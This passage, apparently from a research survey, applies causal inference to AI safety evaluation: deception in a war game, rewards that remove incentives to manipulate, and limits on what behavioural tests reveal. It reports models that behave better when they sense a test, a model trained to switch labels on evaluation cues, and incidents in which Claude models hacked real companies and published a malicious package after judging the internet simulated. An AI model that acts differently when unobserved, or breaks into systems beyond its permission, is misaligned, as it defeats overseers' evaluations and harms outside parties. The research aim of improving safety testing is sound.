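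The paper illustrates its definition of deception with a war game. An army is strong with probability 0.9, and its enemy wants to attack only a weak one. The army gets 2 points for avoiding an attack and 1 for making the move that suits it, which is defending if strong and retreating if weak. In equilibrium, the army always defends, and the enemy attacks only if it sees a retreat. A weak army therefore gets 2 points by defending and 1 by retreating. If the enemy were certain not to attack, a weak army would get 3 points by retreating, so it defends in order to prevent the attack. The enemy doesn't attack because it believes the army is strong, and it would have attacked if it had known the army was weak. By this definition, the weak army deceives the enemy.

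Sahbane and colleagues wrote a program that checks for deception by going through every possible setting of the game. It needs the causal model and both sides' policies, which are available for a small invented game but not for most real agents.

### Rewarding an agent as if one of its influences were absent

Developers sometimes want an agent to do well without using a particular means. For example, a recommender system can raise its score by making its users' tastes more predictable. Its developers could instead score each recommendation as if it had no effect on tastes. But that score depends on a counterfactual within a counterfactual, because they need to know how the user would have responded to the new recommendation with the tastes that an ordinary recommendation would have produced.

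Correa, Lee and Bareinboim (2021), in *Nested Counterfactual Identification from Arbitrary Surrogate Experiments*, explain such nested counterfactuals with exercise (X), cholesterol (M) and heart disease (Y). Exercise may prevent heart disease partly by improving cholesterol. To isolate its other effects, we can ask about Y_{x', M_x}, whether a person would get the disease with exercise level x' but with the cholesterol they would have had at level x. Correa and colleagues prove that such an expression can always be rewritten without nesting:

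P(Y_{x', M_x} = y) = Σ_m P(Y_{x', m} = y, M_x = m)

The joint probability on the right includes both exercise levels for the same person, so it is counterfactual, even though the left-hand side looks like the result of a single elaborate experiment. The joint probability is sometimes identifiable with a known causal diagram and suitable data.

In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) use nested counterfactuals to train agents. They call a part of the world "delicate" if it is hard to say what it should be like and easy to do damage by deliberately influencing it. People's political beliefs are an example. The developer rewards the agent for an action a with the return from a, calculated as if the delicate part, Z, had developed the way it would have under a default action ā. This reward is written U_{a, Z_ā}.

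In the simplest example, an agent wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way earns 1 point and the short way earns 10, but a person is blocking the short way. An ordinary agent pushes the person into a river and takes the short way. An agent whose reward is calculated as if the person were still on the path gains nothing by pushing, so it goes the long way. If the person falls into the river for some other reason, this second agent takes the short way, because it responds to the person's position but has no reason to change it.

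Beyond a single time step, experiments do not identify these rewards without further assumptions. The action changes the rest of the environment, which affects the reward both directly and through the delicate part, and only the direct effect should count. Farquhar and colleagues propose three approximations: simulating a trusted default policy, assuming a rule for how the delicate part changes by itself, or freezing it at its starting value. Freezing replaces the nested counterfactual with an ordinary intervention, do(Z = z). All three remove the agent's incentive to control the delicate part, even if the estimates of how it would have developed are wrong.

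An AI with no incentive to influence people can still influence them. In a simulated recommender system, all three approximations slowed but did not stop the drift in users' tastes, with little loss of accuracy. Even random recommendations caused some drift. The method can also remove influence that people want. Sahbane and colleagues tried it in the war game, where it produced an honest army, and in a second game, where an agent could earn points only by influencing another player's bet, whether honestly or by misleading them. In the second game the agent learned nothing, so the other player lost the honest signals too.

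### When can an interventional requirement replace a counterfactual one?

A developer might want an agent that would do the same in every run whether or not anyone was watching, P(Y_1 = Y_0) = 1. Nobody can test this directly, so the developer might settle for equal rates of obedience, P(Y_1 = 1) = P(Y_0 = 1). That is enough if all that matters is the total number of disobedient runs. But the difference between the rates is

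P(Y_1 = 1) − P(Y_0 = 1) = P(Y_1 = 1, Y_0 = 0) − P(Y_1 = 0, Y_0 = 1)

Equal rates of obedience therefore show only that as many runs obey only when watched as obey only when unwatched. If both rates are 90%, each of these groups could be as large as 10% of all runs. In the reversal model, both rates are 50%, and every run obeys in only one of the two conditions.

Suppose one task in ten gives the agent access to customers' money. When watched, the agent obeys on all of these tasks and disobeys on one in nine of the others. When unwatched, it disobeys on every task that involves money and obeys on all the others. It obeys on 90% of tasks in both conditions, but plainly nobody should leave it unwatched.

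Testers who record the type of task will catch this one. Requiring equal rates within each type is a much better requirement, though still an interventional one, and it works only for features that testers thought to record. The remaining flips could come from the sampler's random draws, in which case they may not matter, or from something in the situation that the agent responds to and the testers missed. Equal rates don't distinguish these cases.

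Fairness researchers face the same choice. Demographic parity requires equal rates of favourable decisions across groups. Kusner and colleagues show that a counterfactually fair predictor also satisfies demographic parity under certain conditions, chiefly that the noise it relies on can be worked out from the person's record and protected attribute. *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity* (2022) makes a stronger claim in its title. But demographic parity does not guarantee counterfactual fairness, because changing the protected attribute could change decisions in opposite directions for different people while the group rates stay equal.

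Sometimes the developer can guarantee the stronger property by design. Kusner and colleagues prove that a predictor is counterfactually fair if it uses only variables that the protected attribute does not affect. Similarly, if fixed code strips the notice from every prompt before the model reads it, and the notice has no other route to the model, the notice cannot change what the model does in any run. Other signs that someone is watching could still affect the model's behavior.

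A tester can check whether an agent intends an outcome by guaranteeing that outcome and seeing whether the agent changes its behaviour. According to Ward and colleagues, this test gives the same result as the definition of intention if the agent chooses the best policy under every intervention and departs from its alternative policy only when doing so is strictly better. Real systems meet these conditions approximately at best. When a user who feared a heart attack asked GPT-4 about taking aspirin, the model urged them to get emergency help. When told that an ambulance was already coming, it answered the question about aspirin, which suggests that it had been aiming to get the user to seek help.

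But GPT-4 also translated instructions for making an explosive, then refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. Taken at face value, the test implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user to make explosives. Ward and colleagues suggest that the added sentence may have made the model recognise what the text was, or give more weight to avoiding harm, so the tester changed more than the one outcome they meant to fix.

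Harm is harder to replace in this way. Richens and colleagues describe an AI assistant that manages an investment for a user, Alice, and can add $10 to her return for certain. An assistant that penalises variance never takes this option. If the penalty is large enough, it cancels her investment instead, because it treats ordinary market losses as if it had caused them. An assistant that penalises counterfactual harm never lowers her expected return.

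A developer could patch the objective to favour the free $10, but Richens and colleagues prove that no such patch works in every environment. Their theorem covers any objective that depends only on the action, the context and the actual outcome, when the user cares about outcomes as well as actions. For each such objective, some change in how actions lead to outcomes would make it favour a needlessly harmful action, even if the agent retrained after the change. An action is needlessly harmful if another would do at least as much good on average with less expected harm. The theorem does not show how likely a deployed system is to encounter such a change.

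## What can behavioural tests establish about a situation the AI has not met?

Testers can try an AI system in almost any one situation, but not in all of them before release. They have to infer how it would behave in the rest from a sample, and how much they can infer depends on how the sample relates to real use.

### What a clean record is worth

Suppose testers draw n independent trials at random from some collection of situations, and the agent obeys its stop instruction in all of them. If its true failure rate over that collection is p, the probability of such a clean record is (1 − p)^n. For 95% confidence, the testers rule out every p that would make a clean record less than 5% likely. The largest p that remains satisfies

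(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n · ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n. After 3,000 clean trials, the testers can put the failure rate below about 0.1% with 95% confidence. This means that testers who always calculate the limit this way will set it too low at most 5% of the time.

The limit applies only to the collection that the trials came from. If 1% of real use falls outside it, the agent might fail every time in that 1%, so the limit on its overall failure rate rises to 0.99 × 0.1% + 0.01 × 100%, or about 1.1%. Even 30,000 clean trials from the same collection would only lower this to 1.01%. Adding 300 clean trials from the missing 1% to the original trials would lower it to about 0.11%, although the confidence could then fall to 90% because either of the two limits might be wrong.

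A dangerous situation can also be inside the collection but too rare for the tests to catch. *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (2026) describes a model with a hidden yes-or-no variable that is on for at most a tiny share of test inputs but is often on in deployment. If the variable is on for one test input in 100,000, 3,000 tests have a 97% chance of missing it. If it is on in a tenth of real use and the model misbehaves whenever it is on, the real failure rate is 10%, a hundred times the limit the testers calculated.

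Repeating a scenario does not make up for a lack of different scenarios. UK AISI's *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research* (April 2026), which found no spontaneous sabotage, used 297 scenarios. One run of each without sabotage would put the sabotage rate below about 1% if the scenarios were a random sample of the situations a research agent meets, but UK AISI constructed them by varying features such as the purpose and method of the research. We would learn more about those 297 scenarios by running each a hundred times, but little about research work in general.

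In another part of the study, UK AISI gave the models transcripts in which sabotage had already begun and let them continue from there. Claude Mythos Preview actively continued the sabotage in 7% of cases, Sonnet 4.6 in 4% and Opus 4.6 in 3%, while Opus 4.7 never did. The ordinary scenarios had not revealed these differences, because none of the four models committed sabotage in them.

### The alignment verifiability theorem

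Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, asks when passing tests can establish that an AI system is aligned, meaning that it follows the intended goals everywhere. The argument needs four definitions:

- A history is a finite sequence of inputs and responses, h = (o₁, a₁, …, o_t, a_t).
- An evaluation regime E is a finite testing procedure. It can reach only a finite set of histories, H_E.
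- A hypothesis θ specifies how the agent behaves in every possible history. It gives the probability π_θ(a | h, z) of each response a, given the history h and any signs z of whether this is a test.
- The indistinguishability set of the true hypothesis contains every hypothesis that gives the same probabilities to all the results that E could produce.

The theorem assumes that the testing is finite, that the hypotheses under consideration include some in which behaviour depends on z, and that two of them, θ and θ', agree throughout H_E but differ somewhere else. Under these assumptions, no test within E can distinguish θ from θ'. This is because the probability of any test transcript is the product of the probabilities of its inputs and responses, averaged over z. All of these are the same under θ and θ', so each transcript has the same probability under both hypotheses.

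The argument depends almost entirely on the assumption that the set of hypotheses is varied enough to include some that agree on the tests but differ elsewhere. If testers could assume that the agent fails equally often in every situation, then 3,000 trials in English would also put an upper bound on its failure rate in Welsh. Santos-Grueiro accepts that a severely restricted set of hypotheses could make alignment identifiable. A less drastic restriction is to assume that the agent uses a single world model for all its choices. Without some such restriction, it is hard to deny that the hypotheses about a language model are this varied, because the model can learn to make its behaviour depend on almost anything in its prompt.

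Further testing outside E could still distinguish θ from θ', whereas no experiment on the notice could distinguish the no-effect model of the watched agent from the reversal model.

Santos-Grueiro illustrates the theorem with a simulated agent that has to cross a grid containing lava. In the test layouts, the bridge always has blue guardrails, but in half of the deployment layouts it has none. One agent always avoids the lava. Another, which has no concept of a test, takes the safe path when it sees enough guardrails and a risky short cut when it doesn't. Over 100,000 test runs each, the careful agent failed in 0.009% and the short-cutter in 0.008%. From eight failures in 100,000 runs, a tester could conclude with 95% confidence that the short-cutter's failure rate was below about 0.014%. In deployment it failed in 48% of runs, against 0.024% for the careful agent.

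Santos-Grueiro also demonstrates the effect in Llama-3.2-3B, a small language model from Meta. The modified model prints one of two harmless labels, REFUSE if its instructions describe an evaluation and COMPLY if they describe deployment. With the standard wording, it printed the right label for every new prompt, so tests with the evaluation wording would never have revealed the other label. With 2,880 reworded instructions, it printed the right label only 15.9% of the time and no valid label two thirds of the time. It printed REFUSE 458 times when the rewording described an evaluation and 501 times when it described deployment, so it was responding to particular words rather than to the concept of an evaluation. Testers could catch a switch this crude by rephrasing their instructions.

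Santos-Grueiro found this model easy to build, and takes that as evidence that a preference for simple behaviour in training will not reliably exclude such switches. The model shows that these switches are possible, but Santos-Grueiro trained it to have one, so it is not evidence of how often ordinary training produces them by accident.

### Is this only the problem of induction?

A sceptic could reply that the theorem restates a problem philosophers have known about since Hume. No number of observations guarantees anything about the next case, yet people reasonably trust bridges and medicines that have passed tests. The sceptic is right about the proof, which does not require the agent to respond to signs of testing. If every test is in English, the tests also cannot distinguish two agents that differ only in how they respond to Welsh.

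Santos-Grueiro's answer is that most statistical inference assumes that how data are collected does not affect the thing under study. When an agent responds to signs of a test, the measurement changes its behaviour. This makes the problem worse because testers usually fill a gap by adding trials that cover it, such as trials in Welsh if they are worried about Welsh. If they are worried that the agent behaves well only in tests, adding more recognisable tests helps little, because each one contains the signs that the agent responds to. In the 3/n calculation, the share of real use outside the tested collection could then be close to 100%.

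However, an agent can treat tests differently only if it can tell them apart from real use. Santos-Grueiro derives a limit on the difference. Let R be the regime (test or deployment), and let Z be everything the agent perceives. The mutual information I(Z; R) measures how much Z reveals about R. If V is the largest difference between test and deployment in the probability of any behaviour, and the two regimes are equally likely beforehand, then

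V ≤ √(2 · I(Z; R))

If what the agent observes reveals nothing about whether it is in a test or in real use, it must behave the same way on average in both. If its observations reveal 0.01 bits, the rate of some behaviour could differ by up to 14 percentage points. Testers can therefore learn more about how the agent would behave in real use by making tests look more like real use, but not by adding more tests of a kind it can recognise.

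### Which mechanisms must tests and deployment share?

Researchers in causal inference call the general problem transportability: when does a result from one setting hold in another? They draw a causal graph and mark each mechanism that differs between the settings. For the watched agent, the graph might look like this:

```
notice X ───► obedience Y ◄─── task T
                   ▲
                   │
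           signs of a test C ◄─── ■
```

The black square marks the only difference between tests and deployment, which is how signs of a test arise. No square points at T, so the mix of tasks is the same in both. No square points at Y, so the agent responds in the same way to the same inputs. This second assumption is plausible if the deployed system has the same weights, sampler and tools as the tested one.

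Under these assumptions, testers can work out the rate of obedience in real use by reweighting their results:

P_real(Y = 1 | do(X = x)) = Σ_c P_test(Y = 1 | do(X = x), C = c) · P_real(C = c)

Suppose that signs of a test are present in 90% of test runs and 5% of real runs, and that the agent obeys 99% of the time when they are present and 80% when they are absent. It would then obey in 97% of test runs but only 81% of real runs.

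The formula fails if a hidden factor influences both C and Y. It also needs test data for every value of C that occurs in real use. If signs of a test had been present in every test run, testers would not know about the 80%, and the rate in real use could be anywhere from about 5% to almost 100%. Evaluation awareness is so troublesome because it can leave testers without this data.

Each further difference would need its own square. If the mix of tasks also differs, testers can record the type of task and reweight by that too. A square pointing at Y is much more serious, because it means that the agent itself responds differently. Retraining a model after testing it adds such a square. Changes to the scaffolding, the software and prompts around a model, can also have a large effect. *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of April 2026* (2026) mentions research in which a single such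 change moved the measured rate of scheming, the covert pursuit of unintended goals, from 0% to 59%.

A result that does not carry over exactly to a new setting may still narrow the range of what could happen there. Park and Lee (2026), in *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making*, derive such bounds on the rewards of actions in a new environment and use them to rule out some actions before anyone tries them there.

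### Can models tell tests from real use?

*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two reasons why a model might recognise a test. The environment might look fake, for example because a simulated user writes oddly, or the task might be one that models rarely get outside tests. To separate them, the researchers took real coding sessions from their own institute, summarised the tasks and ran them again in a simulated environment. They then showed models a real and a simulated session and asked which was the test. The best of the Claude models, a pre-release version of Opus 4.5, was right 62% of the time, and most did worse than chance.

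If no one could tell the two kinds of session apart with more than 62% accuracy, the frequency of any behaviour by the model could differ between them by at most 24 percentage points (2 × 62% − 100%). But a model's answer to a direct question may not use all the information that affects its actions, so the real limit could be higher.

The models did much better at picking out scenarios with an opportunity to sabotage safety research, and often cited the high stakes. Souly and colleagues think this may be partly unavoidable, because models probably don't yet do such work in deployment. They add that suspicion caused by the task would not harm the results if such tasks were equally common in deployment, because the suspicion would arise there just as often. By the same reasoning, the results would carry over to a real opportunity for sabotage if it seemed as test-like to the model as the simulated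 one. The experiment could not check this, because it compared simulated sabotage scenarios with real but ordinary coding work.

In the same study, the pre-release Opus 4.5 mentioned the possibility of a test in 12.7% of cases without extended reasoning and 17.1% with it. Sonnet 4.5 did so in 26.5% and 36.3% respectively. These figures are poor measures of what the models believed. Many of the models that mentioned a test later reasoned confidently as if the situation were real. GPT-5 never mentioned one, but the researchers could not see its reasoning. In UK AISI's next round, all four newer models could reliably tell the test scenarios from deployment data when asked to.

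Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, looks for signs of test awareness beyond what the model says. An investigator examined each transcript of an automated audit with interpretability tools, which read a model's internal activity, and a judge scored the transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that awareness of being tested appeared to shape a concrete choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43% of Mythos 5.2's transcripts reached this score, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. cheema objects that the card gives little idea of how the awareness changed the model's behaviour, or by how much. Without that information, nobody can use the 43% to correct the audit's results.

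### Does recognising a test change what a model does?

To measure how awareness of a test affects behaviour, an experiment must change the signs of a test and keep everything else the same. *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights September 25* (2025) summarises one such experiment on OpenAI's reasoning models. When researchers removed awareness of the test from a model's written reasoning, the rate of covert rule-breaking rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. Inserting such awareness lowered the rate from 24.5% to 18.6%.

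*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, November 2026) tested a much simpler change on two of Anthropic's models. The models worked in an environment with a tempting way to cheat, and in some runs the prompt began with a statement that this was a benchmark of agent behaviour. The statement cut Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% to 7%, but cut the rate of its predecessor, Fable 5.1, only from 57% to 53%. peralice calls the work very tentative, and the comparison covers one environment. Fable 5.2 may also have suspected that the runs without the statement were tests, as they were, so the 34% is not an estimate of how often it cheats in real use.

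In both experiments, the model misbehaved less when it had more reason to think it was in a test. Tests can therefore understate misconduct, but Anthropic's cybersecurity incidents show how they can also overstate it.

### When the model is told that the world is simulated

All four incidents in Anthropic's September 2026 assessment began as capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model hacks a fictional target to find a hidden piece of text. The prompts told Claude that it had no internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the real internet.

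Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 outside systems installed. One of those systems leaked credentials, which the model used to get into a security company's database. An internal research model lost its assigned target, searched for it, and broke into an unrelated system. Claude Opus 4.7 found a real company with almost the same name as its fictional target and attacked it in four separate runs. An early version of Opus 4.6 accidentally made its own target unreachable, repeatedly tried and failed to abandon the task, and then broke into another party's machine.

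The incidents depend on a difference between the situation a model is in and the one that its prompt describes:

| | The environment is simulated | The environment is real |
|---|---|---|
| The prompt implies a simulation | Declared exercise | Anthropic's incidents |
| The prompt implies reality | Typical alignment test | Ordinary deployment |

Most alignment tests are simulations designed to look real, and they fail at this when the model shows evaluation awareness. In two of the incidents, by contrast, Mythos 5 and the internal research model mistook the real internet for a simulation. Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise. The early Opus 4.6 never called its surroundings simulated, but it too treated the machines it attacked as part of the exercise. Anthropic says it had never tested a cybersecurity exercise that mixed signs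 of simulation with signs of reality and had no intended solution within its scope.

The prompt alone does not explain what the models concluded, because they could also see evidence that the internet was real. Anthropic showed each piece of output from the Mythos 5 incident to fresh copies of the model, without the context, and the copies judged 79% of it to come from real systems. During the incident, the model's reasoning clearly treated such evidence as real in only 1% of its actions. A test of whether the model can recognise real systems would therefore have given a misleadingly good result, because the model could recognise them when shown one piece of output at a time but usually didn't during its task.

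Anthropic then edited the transcript at the point where Mythos 5 was about to commit to publishing the package. Stronger evidence that the target was real raised the share of continuations that said it might be real from about 11% to 88%, but the share that took actions outside the exercise stayed at about 45%. Only a line stating that the host was live on the public internet stopped the model from uploading the package by its original route, and even then it looked for a simulated way to do it in 22% of continuations. Testers who had tried only the milder evidence would have concluded that the model behaved the same whether or not the target was real. The reweighting formula therefore needs data for each value of C that occurs in real use, and results at nearby values are a poor substitute.

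With Opus 4.7, the important variable was instead permission. 89% of the time, the model said the company was real, and 75% of the time it said it had permission to access the system. Adding a record showing that the company had existed for years hardly changed how often the model acted against the target (69% before and 67% after). A banner forbidding access cut the rate to 23%, and a firm note from the operator cut it to zero. A causal graph that included signs of a test but left out signs of permission would have missed the main reason for the model's behaviour.

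For its later tests, Anthropic built simulated exercises that reproduced the behaviour in these incidents and in UK AISI's own incident of July 2026. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1. In every harmful run, the model correctly treated some part of the situation as fake. Mythos 5 had made the same judgement in the original incident, where it was wrong. Anthropic acknowledges that it cannot remove this confound. It also notes that the automated auditor tried to provoke misconduct, which probably made the rates higher than they would be in a fixed environment.

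If a model's conclusion about its surroundings is all that matters, these results could still help to predict what it would do on the real internet. Testers would multiply the rate of harm in runs where the model thinks it is in a simulation by the probability that it would wrongly think so on the real internet. They know little about that probability, because the evidence comes from one stretch of one transcript, in which the internal research model had examined its surroundings. When Anthropic replayed that stretch, the model wrongly decided in 75% of replays that its surroundings were simulated. Anthropic suspects that its models may lean towards this conclusion whenever they are unsure, because so much of their training takes place in simulations.

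A model can therefore behave worse if it believes that nothing is real, and better if it believes that someone is grading its conduct. When testers find that a model suspects a test, they need to know which of these it believes before they can say whether their results are too favourable or too harsh. In its September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its assessment of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low", citing greater uncertainty after the recent incidents.

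## How much does it help to assume that the AI acts on a world model?

To predict what an AI system would do in a situation we can't test, we need an assumption that connects that situation to ones we have tested. We could assume that all of the system's choices reflect a single world model, meaning a causal model of its environment. People reason this way about each other. If a doctor's past prescriptions show what she thinks each drug does, we can often guess what she would prescribe for an unusual patient.

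Bellot and colleagues examine the limits of such guesses under favorable conditions. They represent the AI's world model as a structural causal model and call any probability that follows from it a belief. The model only has to match the AI's choices, so "belief" implies nothing about how the AI works inside. They assume that the AI always takes the decision with the highest expected utility according to its world model. They also assume that observers know the AI's utility function and have unlimited data on its decisions and their results in its training environment.

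Grounding is the assumption that ties the world model to these data. An AI is grounded in an environment if its world model gives the right probabilities for the results of every decision it could take there. In symbols, P̂_d(v) = P_d(v) for every decision d, where P̂ comes from the world model, P comes from the environment, and v stands for the values of all the variables. Grounding is plausible for an AI that learned by trial and error in that environment, but it guarantees nothing about what the AI believes about other environments.

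### Two world models behind the same prescriptions

Suppose a medical AI chooses between treatment 0 and treatment 1. The outcome Y is 1 if the patient gets well and 0 otherwise, and blood pressure Z is also either 0 or 1. Patients fall into five equally common types, which differ in ways nobody records. For each type, the table gives the result of treatment 0 and then of treatment 1, first in training and then for patients who also take a second drug that fixes Z at 1. World models A and B differ on the effect of that drug.

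| Patient type | Z in training | Well in training? | Well with Z fixed at 1, model A | Well with Z fixed at 1, model B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | no / yes | no / yes | no / yes |
| 2 | 0 | no / yes | no / no | yes / no |
| 3 | 0 | yes / no | no / yes | yes / no |
| 4 | 1 | yes / yes | yes / yes | yes / yes |
| 5 | 0 | no / no | no / yes | yes / no |
| Share who get well | | 40% / 60% | 20% / 80% | 80% / 40% |

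In training, the AI prescribes treatment 1, which cures 60% of patients, while treatment 0 cures 40%. Both world models fit everything that observers could see in training, but they lead to different prescriptions for patients on the second drug. Under world model A, treatment 1 would cure 80% of these patients and treatment 0 would cure 20%, so an AI with this model would still prescribe treatment 1. Under world model B, treatment 0 would cure 80% and treatment 1 would cure 40%, so an AI with this model would switch to treatment 0. The models are the same for types 1 and 4, whose Z was already 1, and differ for the 60% of patients whose blood pressure the second drug would change.

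This is a gap between the first two layers of Pearl's hierarchy. The data include interventions on the treatment but only observations of blood pressure, and the question is about an intervention on blood pressure. Showing the AI some patients on the second drug would answer the question. A clinical trial of the drug would not, because it would show what the drug does to patients, while the AI's choice depends on what its world model implies about the drug. That part of the world model could be wrong even if the AI is perfectly grounded in its training environment.

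### What can observers rule out?

Bellot and colleagues define the AI's preference gap between two decisions as the difference in their expected utility according to its world model:

Δ = Ê[Y | do(σ, d), c] − Ê[Y | do(σ, d*), c]

Here σ is the change in the environment, c is what the AI knows about the case, and Ê is an average under the world model. Utility runs from 0 to 1, so the gap runs from −1 to 1. The AI prefers d to d* if the gap is positive.

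Observers don't know the gap, but they can calculate its lowest value across all world models that fit the data. If that value is above zero, the AI will not choose d*. An AI is weakly predictable if observers can rule out at least one decision in this way, and strongly predictable if they can rule out all but one. Weak predictability is enough for safety if the decisions they rule out include the dangerous ones. When there are only two options, as with the treatments, the two definitions are equivalent.

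Their Theorem 1 covers changes that fix some variables Z at known values z. It compares the worst that d could do with the best that d* could do. For each decision d, let m_d be the share of training cases that matched the description c and already had Z = z, let r_d be the average utility in those cases, and let k_d be the share of cases in which Z had some other value. The two sides of the comparison are then:

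- Worst case for d: r_d · m_d / (m_d + k_d)
- Best case for d*: (r_d* · m_d* + k_d*) / (m_d* + k_d*)

Observers can rule out d* if and only if the worst case for some d is better than the best case for d*.

Fixing Z at z changes nothing for the cases counted in m_d, so grounding determines what the AI believes about them, and they contribute r_d · m_d to the total utility. The data don't show what the AI believes would happen to the cases counted in k_d, so in the worst case they all fail, and in the best case they all succeed. The denominators are the largest share of cases that could match c after the change, and dividing by them turns the totals into averages.

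The medical AI has no further information about its patients, so both denominators equal 1. Treatment 1 is certain to cure types 1 and 4, which gives a worst case of 0.4. Treatment 0 is certain to cure type 4 and might cure types 2, 3 and 5, which gives a best case of 0.2 + 0.6 = 0.8. The gap in favour of treatment 1 could therefore be as low as −0.4, which is its value in world model B. Treatment 0 has a worst case of 0.2 and treatment 1 has a best case of 1, so the gap in favour of treatment 0 could be as low as −0.8. Both numbers are negative, so observers cannot rule out either treatment.

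A little algebra shows how demanding the criterion is. Let p be the share of training patients with Z = 1, and let r₁ and r₀ be the cure rates of the two treatments among them. Observers can rule out treatment 0 only if

p(r₁ − r₀) > 1 − p

In the example, r₁ is 100% and r₀ is 50%, so p would have to exceed two thirds, but it is only 40%. If p is 50% or less, no difference in cure rates is large enough. If Z was never 1 in training, the lowest possible gap is −1, which observers knew without any data. Assuming a world model therefore helps least with circumstances that were rare in training, which are often the ones developers worry about.

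### More environments and vaguer changes

Observers can get tighter limits if the AI is grounded in several environments. Theorem 2 covers environments in which somebody has already fixed some of the variables that the change will fix. For each decision, observers can use whichever environment gives the tightest limit, and can combine the worst case for d from one environment with the best case for d* from another. Adding an environment never makes the limits looser.

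Suppose, for example, that the change fixes both blood pressure and diet. In ordinary training, 40% of patients had the required values of both. Among them, treatment 1 cured everyone and treatment 0 cured half, so the lowest possible gap in favour of treatment 1 is 0.4 × 0.5 − 0.6 = −0.4, as before. The AI also trained in a hospital that put every patient on the required diet. There, 80% of patients had the required blood pressure, and the cure rates among them were the same. This raises the lowest possible gap to 0.8 × 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.2, so observers can rule out treatment 0 even though nobody has fixed both variables together.

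Everything so far assumes that the AI and its observers know exactly what the change does. Theorem 3 covers the case where the AI learns only that something about Z has changed. Observers then cannot rule anything out, whatever the data, and the gap between any two decisions could be as low as −1.

For example, the medical AI's world model might imply that the change gives every patient the opposite blood pressure from before, and that every cure under treatment 1 and every failure under treatment 0 depended on the patient's old blood pressure. After the change, treatment 1 would then cure nobody and treatment 0 would cure everybody. This world model is bizarre, but it fits the training data perfectly, because grounding restricts only what the AI believes about patients with the blood pressure they actually had.

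Data about the new environment can restore some predictive power. In another version of the example, the AI moves to older patients, of whom 90% have Z = 1, compared with 40% in training. The AI and the observers both know the new figure, but nobody knows why it is higher. By Theorem 4, for patients with Z = 1, the gap in favour of treatment 1 is at least −0.55 and the gap in favour of treatment 0 is at least −1. Observers still can't rule out either treatment by this method. But Theorem 4 is not exact, so the AI might be predictable in some cases where the calculation doesn't show it.

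### Beliefs about fairness

Developers may also want to know whether an AI believes that its decisions are fair. Bellot and colleagues adapt the definition of counterfactual fairness that Kusner and colleagues proposed. Let Z now be a protected attribute, such as race, with values z₀ and z₁. The AI's perceived fairness gap for decision d is how much better people with attribute z₀ would have done, according to its world model, if they had had z₁:

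Υ = Ê[Y_{d, z₁} | z₀, c] − Ê[Y_d | z₀, c]

Grounding determines the second term, which is how well people with z₀ actually do under the decision. According to Theorem 5, the training data place no limit on the first term. If a treatment helps 70% of patients with z₀, the perceived gap could be anywhere from −0.7 to 0.3. The interval always has a width of 1 and contains zero, so observers can never conclude from the AI's behaviour that it regards a decision as unfair, or as close to fair.

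An environment where somebody had set the attribute would supply the missing term, through the same subtraction that showed how patients who chose a human doctor would have done with an AI. But developers usually cannot create such an environment, because nobody can assign people a race at random.

Behaviour reveals slightly more about discrimination under an interventional definition. Bellot and colleagues define an AI's perceived direct discrimination as the difference that setting the attribute would make with all other circumstances held fixed at a particular combination c. Without data, this difference can be anywhere in an interval of width 2. Behaviour narrows the width to 2 − P_d(c), so the improvement is small unless c is common. The AI's beliefs about harm are also counterfactual, but the same paper shows that behaviour does narrow the range of what they could be.

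### Relaxing the assumptions

Real AI systems will satisfy these assumptions only roughly. Bellot and colleagues recalculate the medical example with weaker versions of them, and the results appear below with those for the vaguer changes. Each number is a lower limit on the preference gap, and observers can rule out the less preferred treatment only if that limit is positive.

| What observers assume | Gap in favour of treatment 1 | Gap in favour of treatment 0 |
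|---|---|---|
| Exact grounding; the drug fixes Z at 1 | −0.40 | −0.80 |
| Approximate grounding; the drug fixes Z at 1 | −0.55 | −0.88 |
| The AI pursues a proxy for health; the drug fixes Z at 1 | −0.64 | −0.82 |
| Exact grounding; 90% of patients have Z = 1 for unknown reasons | −0.55 | −1 |
| Exact grounding; Z changes in an unknown way | −1 | −1 |

Approximate grounding here means that the AI's probability for any event in training is within 0.1 of the true one. Bellot and colleagues got the figures of −0.55 and −0.88 by generating random sets of beliefs within this distance and taking the lowest gap among them. The true limits are slightly lower, at −0.6 and −0.9, which we get by shifting a tenth of the probability in the least favourable way for each treatment.

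The third row concerns an AI that has learned its own notion of health, Y*, in place of the measured one. Observers assume only that at least 90% of patients who are healthy by the official measure also count as healthy to the AI. Raising that share to 100% would lift the limits only to −0.6 and −0.8, because the AI might also count unhealthy patients as healthy. If observers know nothing about how Y* relates to Y, both limits fall to −1.

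A further relaxation allows for an AI that only approximately maximises expected utility. Such an AI reliably rejects a decision only if an alternative is better by more than some margin λ, so observers must find a gap in expected utility larger than λ before they can rule anything out.

Knowledge of causal structure, by contrast, can tighten the limits on the gap between treatments. Suppose observers know that nothing unrecorded influences both blood pressure and recovery, and that the AI's world model reflects this. The outcomes of patients whose blood pressure was naturally 1 then show how all patients would respond if the drug fixed it at 1. Among those with blood pressure naturally at 1, treatment 1 cured everyone and treatment 0 cured half, so the gap in favour of treatment 1 is exactly 0.5 and the AI is strongly predictable. Both world models in the table violate this assumption. Bellot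 and colleagues show that making the assumption only among patients who share some recorded characteristic also tightens the limits. But the AI's world model must have the assumed structure, and evidence that the real world has it does not show that the AI's model does.

### Recovering a world model from a policy

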